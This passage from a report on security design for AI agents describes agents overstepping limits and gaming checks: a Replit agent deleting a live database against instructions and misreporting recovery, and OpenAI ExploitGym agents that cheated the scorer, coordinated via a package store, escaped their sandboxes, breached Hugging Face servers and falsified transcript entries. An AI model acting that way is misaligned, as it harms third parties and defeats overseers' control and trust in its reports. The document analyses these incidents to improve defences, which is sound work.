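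The list is more useful as a source of tests. A reviewer can ask whether a new agent can change its own settings, and get a definite answer before anything goes wrong. A reviewer should also ask how people configure the product in practice. The attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, worked only if the developer had turned off approval requests. This is not rare, judging by Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, where a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off.

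### Damage without an attacker

An agent with too many privileges can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit that could write his program and change its live database. Lemkin told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the database anyway. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

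The model could disregard Lemkin's instruction because it was only text. If the agent's credential had worked only on a development database, the live records would have been safe whether or not the agent followed his instruction.

AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, checked commands against an approved list but looked only at the beginning of each line, so it could miss a second command later in the line. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* points out that a model might write such a line by itself while working on a complicated task, so the weakness could cause harm even without an attacker.

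The survey examines five vulnerabilities in AutoGPT and criticizes the repairs because they all limit the consequences and leave the causes, such as prompt injection, in place. Limiting the consequences is partly a strength for scenario-independent assurance. One repair made a configuration file read-only, which protects it against an injection, a mistake or a corrupted model. Another filters dangerous control characters out of text before the user's terminal displays it, which is weaker because the filter has to recognize every variant.

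### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A much larger incident in July 2026 also involved no outside attacker. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the safeguards used in its products so that the results would show the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox without a direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package store inside its research network that could connect to the internet.

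According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used the package store to leave messages for each other and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. There they found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run programs on 41 of its production servers. They also gained administrator access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

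Probably no one would have put the cause on a list of attack scenarios. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. When agents could not solve their tasks, they looked for other ways to get a passing score.

Accounts differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Training a better model may require knowing which account is right, but limiting the harm should not, because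 a boundary has to hold against both motives.

OpenAI assumed that removing the direct connection would keep the agents off the internet. The network controls did block the direct route when one agent tried it. But the package store could make connections on an agent's behalf, so it acted as a confused deputy. In terms of the earlier bound, each sandbox's reach included whatever the package store could do, and OpenAI had underestimated that reach.

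A reviewer could have known that the package store was connected to the internet and would receive requests from programs skilled at breaking software, even though nobody could have been expected to know about the undiscovered flaws. Juglaret and colleagues began with the pessimistic rule that a component should be treated as captured if bad input could corrupt it. A reviewer who applied that rule here would have correctly treated the package store as captured.

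The package store was also a common mechanism. Many workloads used the same credential to access it, which let agents leave messages there without exploiting any flaw. Sharing messages can let many more agents get out. Suppose each of 20,000 isolated agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, but on average only two will. If the agents can leave each other messages, all of them can use what those two found. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

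Other boundaries held. One agent took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing service, but Modal confirmed that its own platform and isolation were intact. At Hugging Face, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a server's credentials and could read information about that server, but the system refused its requests for more. Agents using the other model, an experimental one that drove most of the attack, went from running code in one program to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The damage depended largely on what each captured component could reach, as the bound would predict, although the agents also differed in ability and worked under different conditions.

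OpenAI first responded by removing the package store from the research environment, blocking all outgoing connections and requiring stronger sandboxes. Its longer-term design puts one network control at the sandbox and a separate one around the whole cluster. High-risk work gets no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for particular jobs. Workloads and compromised services should also be unable to change their own network boundaries. Like the design principles, the plan starts from the assumption that any single sandbox, service or machine may already be compromised. The changes still need the test described earlier, with hostile code in full control of one sandbox.

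OpenAI also tested the safeguards it had left out of the evaluation. With the instructions and surrounding software that its products use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100. These preliminary experiments, run by the company itself, measured how often a model tries to attack, not how much it could reach. If 1,000 agents would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold reduction would leave ten, and in July a handful of agents made most of the important discoveries for the rest.

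### What the records could show

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that compromise recording, the reliable recording of break-ins, would work well on computers, because an intruder who gains control can often erase the traces.

The July incident tested this doubt. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI announced its involvement.

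The two companies then matched their evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found that account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. An intruder would have had to alter records at both companies to hide the connection.

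Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did. The roughly 70,000 messages and files showed how the attack grew out of earlier attempts to cheat the scoring program. From the transcripts and messages, the researchers could work out which agents assigned work, when others joined the attack and what reasons they gave. Some of the times are reconstructions and may be slightly wrong.

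The transcripts were not fully reliable. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with them, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues saw only small-scale falsification. In the reasoning they examined, agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and did not mention deceiving people. As of 13 July, agents had found no way to change existing entries.

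OpenAI reports that none of the tampering its staff observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Those logs may not be the same records as the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The 1975 doubt was therefore partly right. Agents could falsify some new entries, but enough of the record survived to reconstruct the attack and detect at least some of the falsification.

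Keeping two records of an agent's commands can make them harder to falsify. The agent's software records the commands the agent requests, while the operating system records the commands that run and sends its log to a machine the agent cannot reach. If the agent disguises a command in the first record, the two records will disagree. That machine becomes part of the trusted computing base for any claim about what happened, so someone still has to protect it.

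A record also limits harm only if somebody acts on it in time. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the package store.

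OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They had the package store rebuilt with tighter controls. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitor that examines models' written reasoning and actions. The company says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so this claim is weaker evidence than catching a new kind of failure would be.

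The new rule for staff may matter more. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to people, since doubt now leads to a pause. If the rule had been in force in June, the responders would have had to show that the ExploitGym run was safe to continue.

Outsiders know this much because OpenAI allowed an investigation and published its own report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. They say the account omits nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to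 establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people and whether the planned repairs address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### What guidance asks for and what agents have

Official and industry guidance mostly repeats the older principles. AWS advises developers to give every agent its own identity and every session its own limited credentials, and to keep the memory of different users and agents separate. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limiting an agent to strictly necessary actions and data, and enforcing some limits outside the model's reasoning, where no text the model reads can override them.

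The Forum's brief also describes existing security frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent, but notes that the institute's Cybersecurity Framework dates from 2014 and was not designed for current agents. Citing the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it attributes prompt injection to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and outside data. It includes OWASP's top-ten list for agent applications, published in December 2025, among the efforts to set shared standards.

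The brief also cites the US National Security Agency on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Software that uses the protocol can let a user give an agent access to a tool for a single task. The protection depends on how carefully developers implement this feature, so an agent that supports the standard may still be unsafe.

These documents state what developers ought to do. Evidence of what they actually do is much scarcer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* examined six open-source agents, three for coding (Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and three for using the web (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern):

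| What guidance asks for | What the six agents had |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | None |
| Access limits on files and networks | Built into one, Codex |
| Different privileges for different parts | Two, OpenHands and Nanobrowser |
| Human approval of critical actions | All three coding agents, no web agent |
| Monitoring for suspicious behaviour | All six kept logs, but none checked them automatically |

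None of the six used information-flow control or formal verification either. The web agents did not request approval, even though they read pages from anywhere and may be logged in to a user's accounts. They tried to hide passwords and other secrets from the model, but often by searching for familiar patterns, which misses secrets in an unfamiliar form.

Agents with the same entry in the table can have quite different protection. Codex runs commands by default in a sandbox with no network and access only to the working folder, and asks the user before running a command outside it. Gemini CLI and OpenHands recommend running the whole agent in a container, but the user has to set it up. Many people keep default settings, so many users probably run these agents without a container. OpenHands also has the model rate the risk of each action and requires approval for those it rates as high. A prompt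 injection that misleads the model could also lower the rating, so the model remains part of the trusted computing base.

The survey covers only six agents and leaves out closed commercial products. Its ratings measure whether a defence exists and how completely it works without manual effort, but not how accurate it is. The agents are also changing quickly, and the versions examined were older than some of the guidance. The table is therefore better evidence that these defences were not yet standard than of how common they are now.

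The Frontier Model Forum, of which OpenAI is a founding member, published a brief advising minimal access on 3 June 2026. At that time, many of OpenAI's research workloads still shared one credential for the package store, and OpenAI stopped giving it to new workloads only after the July outage. The brief was mainly about agents that serve customers, and research environments have different needs. But the agents in OpenAI's research environment had fewer safeguards than the company's products, so they needed narrow credentials more.

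Some of the gap between guidance and practice comes from unanswered questions. The Forum lists "adaptive least privilege" as a subject for further research. Under this approach, an agent gets each permission only when a task needs it and loses it immediately afterwards. An agent that updates a user's calendar from his inbox every morning would have to ask for the same permissions every day. If the user makes them permanent to avoid this, the agent will hold them all day for a job that takes a minute.
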